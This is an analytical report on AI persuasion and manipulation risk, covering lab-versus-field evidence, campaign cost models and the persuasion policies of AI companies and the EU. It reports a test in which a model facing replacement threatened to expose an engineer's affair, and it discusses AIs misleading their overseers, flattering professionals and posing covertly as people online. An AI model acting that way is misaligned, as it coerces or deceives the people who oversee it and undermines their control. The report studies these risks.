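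In simulated conversations about policy, Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* found manipulative cues in 64.5% of responses when the model was instructed to manipulate and 22.3% when it was given only a goal. Both rates were more than twice as high as in conversations with people. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to real and simulated participants behaving differently, though they could also let the model act more aggressively when no person was present. In both settings, the instructions to manipulate roughly tripled the rate. Simulated conversations may therefore be adequate for comparing two sets of instructions, but not for estimating how often users would encounter manipulation.

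One solution is to test a simulation against people first and rely on it only if it matches them. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) calls this approach "validate-then-simulate", and describes earlier research in which models' survey answers varied widely in how well they matched people's. A good match on one topic is therefore weak evidence of a good match on another. This is a serious difficulty for persuasion research, because simulations would be most valuable for dangerous topics, such as extremist recruitment, where researchers can't ethically try to recruit real people to check the simulation.

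## Why laboratory persuasion may not carry over to the world

In persuasion experiments, researchers pay people to listen to one side and usually ask for their opinion again straight away. Someone who wants to influence the public has to find people willing to listen, faces opponents who answer back, and needs the effect to last for weeks. Several writers therefore accept the laboratory results but doubt that AI persuasion is as dangerous as they suggest. The AI Security Institute, whose researchers worked on the largest experiments, says only that conversational AI can be persuasive "under controlled conditions".

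### Three critics of the laboratory evidence

Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the easy part. He thinks it is hard to get someone's attention, and harder still to change a view they already hold. He expects these obstacles to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future, including good uses such as helping smokers quit.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Linch's (2026) best guess is that current AI systems persuade better than the median person but not as well as the median professional, such as a salesperson making sales. AI systems have beaten professional canvassers in experiments, but he gives more weight to his impression that AI persuasion has had little effect elsewhere. He also thinks the donation experiment's result is overstated, because the canvassers were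 competing for fractions of a pound.

Tadepalli (2026) says in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that laboratory persuasion has not translated into persuasion in the world. He calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants volunteer their attention, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and trust the chatbot by default.

Simon and Linch disagree partly about what counts as persuasive ability. Simon treats attention as an obstacle that even a very persuasive system would face. Linch counts winning attention and building relationships as part of persuasion, so he takes AI systems' failure to reach people as a sign that they are less persuasive. This affects what each would expect from better models. If winning attention is a skill, later systems may learn it, but if attention is scarce, greater skill may mostly help one persuader take it from another.

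### The search for effects in the 2026 midterm elections

Tadepalli's main evidence comes from the American midterm elections of November 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project estimated that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements (NHPR, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, 2026). More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. One advertisement showed Democratic politicians in ancient Greek armour hiding inside a Trojan horse. Strategists from both parties thought the advertisements had little effect, and one suggested that voters found them too absurd.

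These advertisements are a poor test of the laboratory results. In the experiments, AI systems did best when they could hold a conversation, but campaigns used AI to make videos, which can't respond to a viewer's doubts. Election results are also weak evidence of an advertisement's effect. A deepfake supporting Ken Paxton in the Republican Senate primary in Texas showed his rival dancing with a Democrat. Paxton won the primary and then, after more deepfakes, lost the general election, but neither result shows how many votes the deepfakes changed.

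Tadepalli also argues that if AI messages had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This counts against a very large effect late in the campaign. But the polls would already have included anyone persuaded earlier, and a four-point error could easily hide a one-point shift in either direction.

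His evidence on text messages is more relevant because it involves chatbots that talk to voters. One campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Out of 100,000 voters, that would be 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long exchanges. An hour is a demanding standard, since conversations in the experiments often took about ten minutes. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns using the technology to hear from more voters and only sometimes to persuade them. Still, the low reply rate supports the claim that attention is hard to get.

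Tadepalli relies on OpenAI's first report on influence operations, in which no operation went above Category Two of the Breakout Scale, although some later operations did. He also mentions hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting Nvidia sell chips to China. He doubts that they changed anyone's mind, but calls this evidence anecdotal.

### A simple model of reach

A short formula can separate the difficulty of getting attention from the difficulty of changing a mind:

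people changed = people reached × share who engage × share changed per conversation × share of the change that lasts

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Chen, Kalla and colleagues advertised on Meta's platforms, offering people $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (about 0.9%) wrote at least two messages. In a separate experiment with 5,198 people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that immigrants without legal status should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Support rose by about 13 percentage points compared with a control group. After five weeks, about 5 points of that increase (38%) remained.

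The table applies these figures to an imaginary campaign that shows its advertisement to a million people, then changes one or two factors at a time. The results are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Version of the campaign | Engage | Changed per conversation | Change that lasts | People changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.9% | 13% | 38% | 445 |
| Chatbot is twice as persuasive | 0.9% | 26% | 38% | 889 |
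| Effect never fades | 0.9% | 13% | 100% | 1,170 |
| Every conversation succeeds | 0.9% | 100% | 38% | 3,420 |
| Every conversation succeeds and the effect never fades | 0.9% | 100% | 100% | 9,000 |
| One person in five engages | 20% | 13% | 38% | 9,880 |
| Everyone engages | 100% | 13% | 38% | 49,400 |

Doubling any factor doubles the result, but some factors can increase more than others. The share of people changed per conversation could rise less than eightfold before it reached 100%, and the share of the change that lasts could rise less than threefold, while engagement could rise more than a hundredfold. Engagement therefore matters most in this example. A chatbot that permanently persuaded everyone who talked to it would change fewer minds than an ordinary one that a fifth of the audience would talk to.

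The formula treats the factors as independent, which they probably aren't. People who choose to talk to a political chatbot may be unusually open to its arguments, or may already agree with it. The formula also leaves out opponents. If a rival campaign's chatbot moved 400 people in the other direction, the first campaign's net gain would fall from 445 people to 45.

### Cost per persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues used the same reasoning to compare the cost of chatbots with that of ordinary campaigning. They first tested whether chatbots persuaded people more than political videos did when people had to give both their attention. In the tuition experiment, the chatbot was about as persuasive as a three-minute video of a teacher explaining why he supported the policy. In a second experiment with 5,267 people, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than real 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements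 about immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. The models in both experiments are much older than the best ones that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested in 2026, so the comparison may understate how persuasive current chatbots can be.

The researchers then estimated the cost of each persuaded voter, meaning someone who supports the policy about a month later because of the campaign. Political practitioners told them that a YouTube advertisement cost about 5 cents per view. The researchers assumed that advertisements would have 1% of their measured effect outside an experiment, reducing a lasting effect of 5 points to 0.05. A campaign would then persuade one viewer in 2,000, at a cost of $100.

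A conversation with a chatbot cost between $2.39 and $3.68, depending on how the researchers recruited people. They assumed the conversations would keep their full effect of 5 percentage points, or one person in 20, so each persuaded voter would cost between $48 and $74. Chatbots look cheaper than advertisements mainly because the researchers discounted the effect of advertisements by 99% and didn't discount the effect of chatbots at all. The remaining 1% was the lowest answer in a survey of 12 experts, whose median answer was 14%. The table shows how the comparison changes when 14% replaces the original assumptions.

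| Share of the experimental effect that survives | Advertisements | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for advertisements, 100% for chatbots (as in the study) | $100 | $48 to $74 |
| 14% for advertisements, 100% for chatbots | $7 | $48 to $74 |
| 14% for both | $7 | $341 to $526 |

There are reasons to discount advertisements more heavily than chatbots. Someone who writes to a chatbot is at least taking part, whereas someone waiting for a YouTube video can look away from the advertisement. Chen and colleagues chose the lowest figure because campaigns often have minimal effects and experts tend to be overconfident about persuasion. But they also found that their paid volunteers were more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who came through Meta, so chatbots need some discount too. The study doesn't establish which method is cheaper.

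The survey website where Chen and colleagues found volunteers has about 110,000 active users in the United States, and a campaign that reached all of them would gain about 5,500 supporters. Showing their Meta advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 supporters. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and gain 21,000 supporters if 1% of them talked to the chatbot, or 294,000 if 14% did. Chen and colleagues conclude that chatbots are not currently a substantially greater mass persuasion threat than existing methods, but that this could change as models improve and more people use them.

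### Field experiments on campaign contact

Before chatbots existed, political scientists already had reason to expect small effects from persuasion outside the laboratory. In a field experiment, a campaign randomly chooses which voters to contact, and researchers compare them with those it didn't contact. The campaign has to find its own audience, the other side is also campaigning, and nobody pays voters to listen. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 such experiments and estimated that contact had no average effect on which candidate people chose. They added nine experiments of their own, which increased the evidence on personal contact tenfold, and again found an average effect of zero.

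This fits Simon's view that settled opinions are hard to change, since many voters in a general election have chosen a party before anyone contacts them. It also gives a reason to doubt that a better persuader would make much difference. If a human canvasser's effect is close to zero, a chatbot three times as persuasive would still have little effect.

However, an average effect of zero can include groups of voters who do respond. In a summary of their research, Kalla and Broockman describe how the organisation Working America ran early experiments to find such voters, who remained persuadable until election day. In one state, this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polling, past experience and intuition. AI systems could make such experiments cheaper by holding the conversations. The campaign would then use personal data to decide whom to approach, rather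 than to tailor each message, which added little in the largest laboratory study.

### Reasons to expect larger effects

Companies that run chatbots already have an audience, so the low response to advertisements may not limit them. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of those users asked about one political issue, and that the chatbots favoured one side as effectively as in the tuition experiment. By the same formula, about 299,000 people would still hold a changed opinion five weeks later, without any paid advertising.

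A political campaign or foreign government couldn't do this directly, because it doesn't control what the major chatbots write, but it could try to influence their answers from outside. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, an article on the security specialist Bruce Schneier's website, compares this with search engine optimisation and predicts that people will write online in ways that earn them a place in chatbots' answers. Because AI companies may already have an audience, they and anyone able to influence their models are a larger concern than campaigns that have to recruit listeners. Tadepalli's evidence has little bearing on this, because he looked mainly at advertisements, text messages and fake accounts. But researchers can put the same question to a public chatbot thousands of times, so a strong and consistent bias would be hard to hide.

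Covert persuasion by individual accounts is harder to observe. Researchers in Zurich secretly had AI accounts argue with people on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to challenge their opinions. Eagleman writes in *when the bots came to debate* that nobody noticed for four months. According to Linch, the accounts were better at changing people's minds than 98% of the forum's users. They also lied about who they were. One claimed to be a rape victim, and another a trauma counsellor. Linch considers the experiment unethical, but thinks this makes it more realistic, because people who use AI to manipulate others will also lie.

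Linch contrasts this result with an OpenAI test where paid raters placed GPT-4o's written arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones. He thinks the difference suggests that laboratory tests may understate what models can do. But the raters judged how persuasive an argument seemed, while ChangeMyView users reported whether they had changed their minds. Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI for relying on raters' impressions, because people are poor judges of which messages will work. The forum is also an easier setting than most of the internet, since its users come to have their opinions challenged.

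Tadepalli maintains that there is no evidence of AI persuasion outside the laboratory. The Reddit experiment makes that claim harder to defend, but it doesn't show that such persuasion is common. If nobody can detect covert accounts, the absence of known cases is only weak evidence that such accounts are rare, and it isn't evidence that they are numerous. Very large effects would probably appear in polls or elections eventually, but small ones might never appear.

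People who talk to the same chatbot every day may also respond differently from volunteers who talk to one once. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them and grow attached, though they add that such long use would be expensive for an influence campaign. A company whose customers already pay for a companion app wouldn't have that problem.

Even without greater trust, a persuasive effect that fades quickly could matter for people who talk to a chatbot often. Suppose that each conversation persuades 13% of the people who don't yet hold the new opinion, and that 62% of those persuaded return to their old opinion within five weeks. Five weeks after a single conversation, 5% of people would still hold the new opinion. If the conversation were repeated, the share holding it just before each new conversation would settle at about 7.5% with one conversation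 every five weeks, and about 38% with one every week. This assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, and that people who resisted before are as likely to be persuaded as anyone else. Both assumptions probably make the last two figures too high.

Some effects also last longer than those in the tuition experiment. Linch cites a study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction was still present two months later.

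### Mass influence and the persuasion of a few people

The objection about attention applies mainly to attempts to influence the public. Alignment researchers worry more about attempts to influence the people who oversee AI systems, whose job requires them to read what the systems write. In that respect, an experiment that pays volunteers to listen resembles an overseer's situation more than a voter's.

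The fading of persuasive effects also matters less when the target is a reviewer. An opinion about a tax has to last until election day to affect a vote, but a reviewer who is wrongly convinced for an afternoon can approve something in that time. Colleagues might reverse the decision later, if they notice the mistake and the decision can still be undone.

Professionals may also struggle to check a model by questioning it. MIT Sloan describes professionals who challenged a language model's analysis. The model replied with more figures, which made it seem precise, and kept restating its original reasoning in new ways. It also praised their contributions and used "we" as if they were partners. Questioning a model is a good check only if its answers are honest. Such replies don't prove that the professionals made worse decisions, but they do mean that attention alone wouldn't protect them.

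The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a more extreme, speculative possibility, in which future AI systems influence one person both directly and through allies, constituents and social media. Influencing one person this way would, however, require reaching far fewer people than a campaign to change public opinion.

The other parts of the objection still apply to people in important positions. Unlike the volunteers in most experiments, they often have settled views and relevant knowledge, and they may have colleagues who argue back. The number of people who have to agree also matters. Suppose five reviewers decide independently, and each has a 13% chance of being wrongly persuaded, a figure borrowed from the tuition experiment for illustration. If any one of them can approve a piece of work, there is about a 50% chance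 that at least one will do so wrongly. If three of the five must approve it, the chance of wrongful approval falls below 2%. But reviewers who read the same explanation may make the same mistake, and requiring several approvals would then help less.

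## Manipulation in company safety policies and the European code of practice

Developers have to decide whether to release a model before they know how much influence it will have. Several have written safety policies for such decisions, and many of these policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer must add safeguards. OpenAI set thresholds for persuasion in 2023 and removed them in April 2025. The European Union then published a code of practice that names harmful manipulation as a risk its signatories must assess. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025.

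### OpenAI's persuasion category

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI graded each category from "low", for risks that were not yet a significant problem, to "critical". For persuasion, critical meant that a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. According to Fortune (2025), the company had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk. This limit applied to the model's rating after OpenAI had added its safeguards.

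OpenAI rated GPT-4o medium risk for persuasion in August 2024. Its text was more persuasive than human writing in three of twelve comparisons, but not overall. For later models, the company relied on tests that were easier to run. In one, raters compared a model's arguments with replies from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. In others, a model had to talk a second model into giving it money or saying a secret word. Because the second model stood in for a person, a high score might only have meant that language models are easy to fool. OpenAI never published a persuasion rating above medium, so the category didn't block any release.

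OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped its persuasion category. The new version covers only severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A risk must also meet five criteria before OpenAI tracks it closely. The company says persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but it doesn't say which criteria they fail. The last column of the table suggests how well persuasion might meet each one.

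| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | How persuasion might fare |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from the ability to severe harm | Possible, for example through political violence, but hard to trace |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for severe harm | Experiments track changes of opinion, which is not the same |
| Severe | A plausible scenario that meets the definition | No AI influence operation described earlier came close |
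| Net new | An outcome that the tools of 2021 could not produce at that scale or cost | Russia ran a large campaign in 2016 without language models, but AI may lower the cost |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or cannot undo | Most measured changes of opinion fade within months, but an election result lasts for years |

Persuasion does badly on most of these criteria, so the decision is consistent with the company's definition. But the definition excludes process harm and covers outcome harm only when it is enormous. A chatbot that manipulated millions of people into slightly worse decisions would probably not qualify.

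OpenAI also argued that many persuasion risks need society-wide solutions. It mentioned its work on C2PA, a technical standard for recording where images and other media come from, and its support for state laws on the same subject. Such records could help people recognise a deepfake, but they would do little for someone talking to a chatbot, who already knows that a machine wrote the text. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) adds that the company would restrict the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and keep investigating misuse.

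In its 2025 framework, OpenAI stopped tracking the persuasion of the public but kept studying some of the ways a model might mislead the people responsible for it, which is part of the alignment researchers' concern. These fall under the framework's "research categories", which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds. One category is a model's ability and tendency to undermine its safeguards, including by deception. Another is acting without human direction over long periods, which can include tricking people into giving access to a system.

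### Criticism of the removal

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was thinking of mundane, reversible harms, and that much more persuasive models could do harm that is neither mundane nor reversible. He adds that such a model might persuade other AI systems. That would matter for oversight, because developers increasingly use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. He also objects that the new framework drops the old one's separate category for unknown threats and leaves OpenAI to add a threat once somebody has identified it.

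Mowshowitz is right that present harms are a poor guide to what a far more capable system could do. But nobody has demonstrated the kind of persuasion he fears, and setting a threshold for it would require a test that can detect it.

Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune that OpenAI seemed to be treating persuasion no longer as a core risk but as a matter for society and regulation, or for its existing guidelines. In the same article, the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler criticised the framework for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, which have had extra training for a particular purpose. Such training can make a model more persuasive, but restoring the tests would not by itself have led to tests for persuasion, since the framework no longer covered it.

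### OpenAI's policies in 2026

Manipulation returned to OpenAI's safety documents in May 2026, when the company published the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to explain how it meets its obligations under California law and the European code. The framework lists harmful manipulation alongside cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks. The new framework has a lower threshold for severe harm, which includes any single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

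The company describes three tiers of increasing ability for each of the other three risks, but none for harmful manipulation. It calls its approach "exploratory" and says monitoring after release may deal with the risk better than tests before release. A model that blackmailed its supervisor would fall under loss of control, which covers autonomous conduct that would be extortion if a person did it.

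OpenAI announced further changes on 18 August 2026, after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence suggested that its Astra model had critical cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised better monitoring, alignment and security, but didn't mention persuasion. Two weeks later, according to its *Path to Astra*, OpenAI was still applying the April 2025 framework.

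OpenAI's firmest rule against manipulation is in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI says it will not allow anyone to use its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. The rule also covers business customers, so it seems to forbid a lender from instructing an OpenAI model to frighten borrowers. OpenAI revised the document in October 2026, and Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that this rule and the other "red lines" are unchanged. Under the new version, models should help users make their own decisions, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. This guidance is close to what ethicists want, and it applies even when the harm isn't severe.

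OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the document. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against their developers' published principles. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 79% on average, but lower on avoiding political manipulation. GPT-4.1 graded its own answers for this score, so it may be too high, and the model is now old.

### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced its manipulation threshold in September 2025, in the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework. The definition, quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), covers models with manipulative abilities powerful enough that someone could misuse them to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes contexts that the company has identified. The threshold applies only if this could reasonably be expected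 to result in additional harm on a severe scale, and the framework does not quantify any of these conditions.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* places harmful manipulation under misuse, with weapons and cyberattacks, so its manipulation threshold suits security specialists. The company kept this threshold in version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Misalignment has a separate section, with a level for stealth and situational awareness, and a model that manipulated its own supervisors would belong there. A companion app whose model had learned to make users feel guilty, without anyone intending it, would fit neither section well.

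Google DeepMind first reported test results in documents released with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and concluded that the model had not reached the threshold. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* later added a measure of how often the model used manipulative techniques, because a developer can reliably observe a model's behaviour before release, but not its effects on society.

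In those experiments, the investment chatbots changed far more minds than the cards did, but the threshold's wording doesn't specify how much larger the difference would have to be to meet it. Because the money was imaginary, the experiments also couldn't establish whether severe harm was likely. In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) still described the threshold as exploratory. OpenAI also calls its own approach exploratory, but it argues for relying mainly on monitoring, whereas Google DeepMind has tested its model on people.

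### Anthropic's approach

Anthropic's main safety policy is its Responsible Scaling Policy. The October 2024 version, since revised, acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but set no threshold for them, because Anthropic thought the ability was not yet well enough understood. OpenAI interpreted much the same evidence differently and still had its persuasion category at the time.

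Anthropic has instead looked for manipulation when checking whether a model's goals and behaviour are what the company intended. The system card, or safety report, released with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 lists attempts to push users towards certain views among the behaviours Anthropic searched for. It also describes tests set in an invented company, where the model was given information that it would be replaced and often threatened to reveal an engineer's affair. This is coercion rather than manipulation, because the engineer would know exactly what the model was doing. Such tests show what a model does without instructions to manipulate, which is what alignment researchers most want to know, but they are less useful for estimating how much a propagandist could achieve with the model.

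### The European code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) comes closer than any of these policies to covering all three communities' concerns. It describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. Security specialists study influence on populations, and the decision-makers could include people who oversee AI systems. The code also emphasises influence that people can't reasonably detect, which is close to the hidden-influence view of manipulation.

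OpenAI's governance framework borrows the phrase about strategic distortion but doesn't mention decision-makers. Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* interprets both the code and the AI Act as defining manipulation mainly by harmful outcomes, and argues that tests before release should also cover the process of manipulation.

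The code treats harmful manipulation as one of four specified risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess. For each, signatories must:

- analyse how the model could cause harm, using tests and other evidence
- define measurable tiers of risk, based at least partly on the model's abilities
- decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and add safeguards if it isn't
- report their reasoning to the European Commission's AI Office
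- track and report serious incidents

OpenAI's framework seems to fall short on the second duty, since it has no tiers for manipulation. OpenAI could reply that the science is so new that any tier it invented would give false precision.

By August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral had signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains these duties, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act itself requires developers of such models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it meets this requirement.

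Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce that requirement. It can demand documents, test a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model on the European market or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply to models, while Article 5 bans particular manipulative systems and uses. The AI Office could, for example, ask OpenAI how it decides that the risk of manipulation is acceptable when it has no tier to compare that risk with.

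### Whether persuasion needs a capability threshold

A threshold could give early warning. Outside researchers could only discover how much more persuasive the newer GPT-4o was after its release. A company that ran the same experiment on every model would notice such a jump before release. With a threshold, it would also have decided how to respond before it had a finished product to sell.

Thresholds could also make duties more comparable between companies. A developer that delays a persuasive model may lose customers to one that doesn't. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and remains more protective than the rival. The framework doesn't cover persuasion, so OpenAI has no agreed level of protection against it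 to relax. Shared thresholds would still need comparable tests, and results on simulated participants vary too much for that.

The main difficulty is deciding where to set the threshold. In biology, OpenAI can point to a recognisable step, which is a model giving novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. Persuasion has no such step between an attitude shift of 7 points and one of 8. The human baseline is a doubtful boundary, because AI systems have already passed it in text conversations without an obvious disaster. Their advantage also depends on how fast and how much they can write, so the same model could be above the threshold in one product and below it in another.

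Limits on persuasiveness could also hinder lawful uses. A charity, a doctor or a political party may have good reasons to want a persuasive chatbot. Models were most persuasive when they gave many facts, so a limit might make them worse at explaining things. OpenAI's 2023 rule was particularly blunt because it barred the release of any model rated above medium. A threshold could have milder consequences, such as closer monitoring, checks on customers who run political campaigns, or independent tests of how often the model deceives people.

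The harm also depends on how many people use a model and for what. This is the best argument for OpenAI's preference for monitoring, since an influence operation is easier to recognise from a pattern of accounts than from a model's test score. But monitoring begins only once people are using the model. A company also can't monitor copies that others run on their own machines, or what operators do with other tools, as in the campaign against Sanae Takaichi. A threshold that triggers monitoring and further tests seems more defensible than either a ban on persuasive models or no threshold.

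### One test result under different policies

Suppose a company tests a new model on 3,000 people. When the model argues for a policy, it shifts opinions by 13 points, while professional canvassers shift them by 7. When it has a goal but no instructions to manipulate, 9% of its replies contain a manipulative technique. In separate tests, it never tries to mislead the people who check its work. The table shows what each policy would probably require.

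| Policy | What would matter most | Likely action |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | The 13 points, if safeguards didn't reduce them | Possibly a "high" rating and no release |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Neither figure, because persuasion is outside the framework | Release, subject to the Model Spec and rules on political use |
| OpenAI's governance framework, 2026 | Signs of organised misuse after release | Release and monitor |
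| Google DeepMind | Whether misuse could cause severe harm in a high-stakes context | Probably release, since Gemini 3 Pro stayed below the threshold |
| Anthropic, 2024 policy | The 9%, as evidence about the model's behaviour | No threshold to apply, but further study of the behaviour |
| EU code of practice | The risk to populations and important decision-makers | Assess the risk, justify accepting it and report to the AI Office |

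The response would change if the model persuaded the public no better than a leaflet but misled its reviewers in 9% of tests. The model might have rated low in OpenAI's old persuasion category. Anthropic would treat the 9% result as a serious sign of misalignment, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind would have to address it under headings other than manipulation. The code could cover it as manipulation if the reviewers counted as high-stakes decision-makers.

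If the 9% consisted entirely of guilt trips that a companion app used whenever someone said goodbye, each user might lose only a few minutes, so none of the thresholds would clearly apply. OpenAI's Model Spec would come closest to forbidding this, because it protects people's autonomy without requiring severe harm, but it is the company's own rule and applies only to OpenAI's models.

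## Whether the three communities could share a measurement

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the European Commission could respond differently to the same test result because their rules cover different harms. Ethicists, security specialists and alignment researchers have a similar problem. Most of the studies described so far recorded what one community needs but not what the others would want to know. The table compares eight cases.

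| Case | Who influences whom | What makes it wrong | Outcome measured | Time | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi survey | People or AI systems influence the public | Mainly the damage that follows | Estimated chance of each level of harm | Up to 2030 | The same period with better safeguards |
| EU ban | A provider or its system influences users | The technique, if significant harm is likely | Impaired decisions and probable harm | No fixed period | What people would otherwise have decided |
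| Companion chatbots' farewells | A product influences its customer | It exploits emotions such as guilt | Further use after a goodbye | Minutes | Farewells without the tactic |
| Influence operations | A state or contractor influences a population | The real source is hidden | How far the message spreads | Weeks to years | Usually none |
| Training on human approval | A model influences the people who judge it | They approve wrong answers | Share of wrong answers approved | 3 to 10 minutes per answer | The model before training |
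| AI systems against expert persuaders | A system influences paid volunteers | Nothing, unless its claims mislead | Attitude shift and donations | At once and months later | A neutral chat, and human persuaders |
| Google DeepMind's tests | A system with a hidden goal influences paid volunteers | It uses manipulative cues | Opinions, petitions and small payments | At once | Biased texts on cards |
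| Company safety policies | A customer or the model influences the public | Severe harm | Test results or signs of misuse | Before or after release | A threshold, if the company has one |

The communities can disagree about what makes influence wrong and still share data. An ethicist who objects to a guilt trip and a security analyst who objects to a fake account could both use a study that recorded the message, its source and its effect. Sharing is harder when the communities want to measure different outcomes, because nobody can recover an outcome that a study didn't record.

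Most of the cases involve comparing what happened with what would have happened without the influence. The EU's ban covers decisions that people would not otherwise have taken, and a control group is the standard way to estimate those. Influence operations are the main exception, since investigators usually discover them too late to establish a baseline.

Only the training experiment used questions with correct answers. People disagree about whether a government should cap rents, and the question has no agreed answer, so an experiment on it can show that participants changed their opinions but not that they became less accurate. Alignment researchers need to know whether a reviewer ended up with the wrong answer.

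Even studies that set out to measure persuasion do it in different ways. Hölbling and colleagues found that researchers had used attitude change, intentions, compliance with a request, support for a policy and people's impressions of how effective a message was. They warn that these impressions may overestimate success. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) ran 192 debates between people and language models on a British political topic. They ranked the debaters by 9,702 crowd judgements, and separately with software that picked winners using a formal theory of argument. The models dominated the crowd's ranking but did substantially worse under the formal scoring, where people remained competitive. Neither method records whether anyone changed their mind, so a company could report crowd judgements, formal scores or measured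 changes of mind as persuasiveness.

### Parts of a test that everyone could use

Researchers have proposed parts of a common test but haven't agreed on one, so the design outlined here is this report's own analysis of what existing studies could contribute. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) calls for tests of interactive persuasion that restrict the model's access to personal data, impose limits like those of real platforms, include hostile goals such as fraud and harassment, and measure changes in belief or behaviour. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list jointly designed evaluations and standards among the ways ethics and safety researchers could work together, but they don't propose a persuasion test.

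A shared experiment could start with the design most persuasion researchers already use, then ask people for their opinions again a month later. The researchers would publish their analysis plan in advance, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues did, so that they couldn't pick the most striking result afterwards.

The question set would need questions about disputed policies, to measure how people's attitudes shifted, and factual questions with known answers, to show whether the system made people more or less accurate. It would also need choices involving small sums of money, to show whether people acted on their new opinions. To stop companies from training models on the exact questions, the organisers could publish some and keep the rest private.

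Two control groups would be better than one, with one given a neutral chat and the other a one-sided leaflet. Google DeepMind compared its chatbots only with one-sided texts, so nobody can directly compare its results with those of experiments that used a neutral chat.

The human baseline is the most expensive part, because skilled persuaders cost far more than participants. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reused a human estimate from an earlier study by Chen and colleagues. This saves money, but part of any gap between the models and the human persuaders could come from different participants or a different date. The organisers could recruit human persuaders once a year, on the same questions and in the same chat window, and compare that year's models with them. They would also have to record how fast and how much each system wrote,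 since AI systems lost their lead over trained debaters when researchers limited both.

Claim checking could follow the automated method used in the British experiments, but professional fact-checkers would need to review a sample from every model, not from just one model.

Finally, everyone would need to report results in the same format, including the exact model version, its instructions, whether its safeguards were on, the standard deviation of the ratings and the number of participants who dropped out. Without the standard deviation, another team can't easily compare a 5-point shift on one scale with a half-point shift on another.

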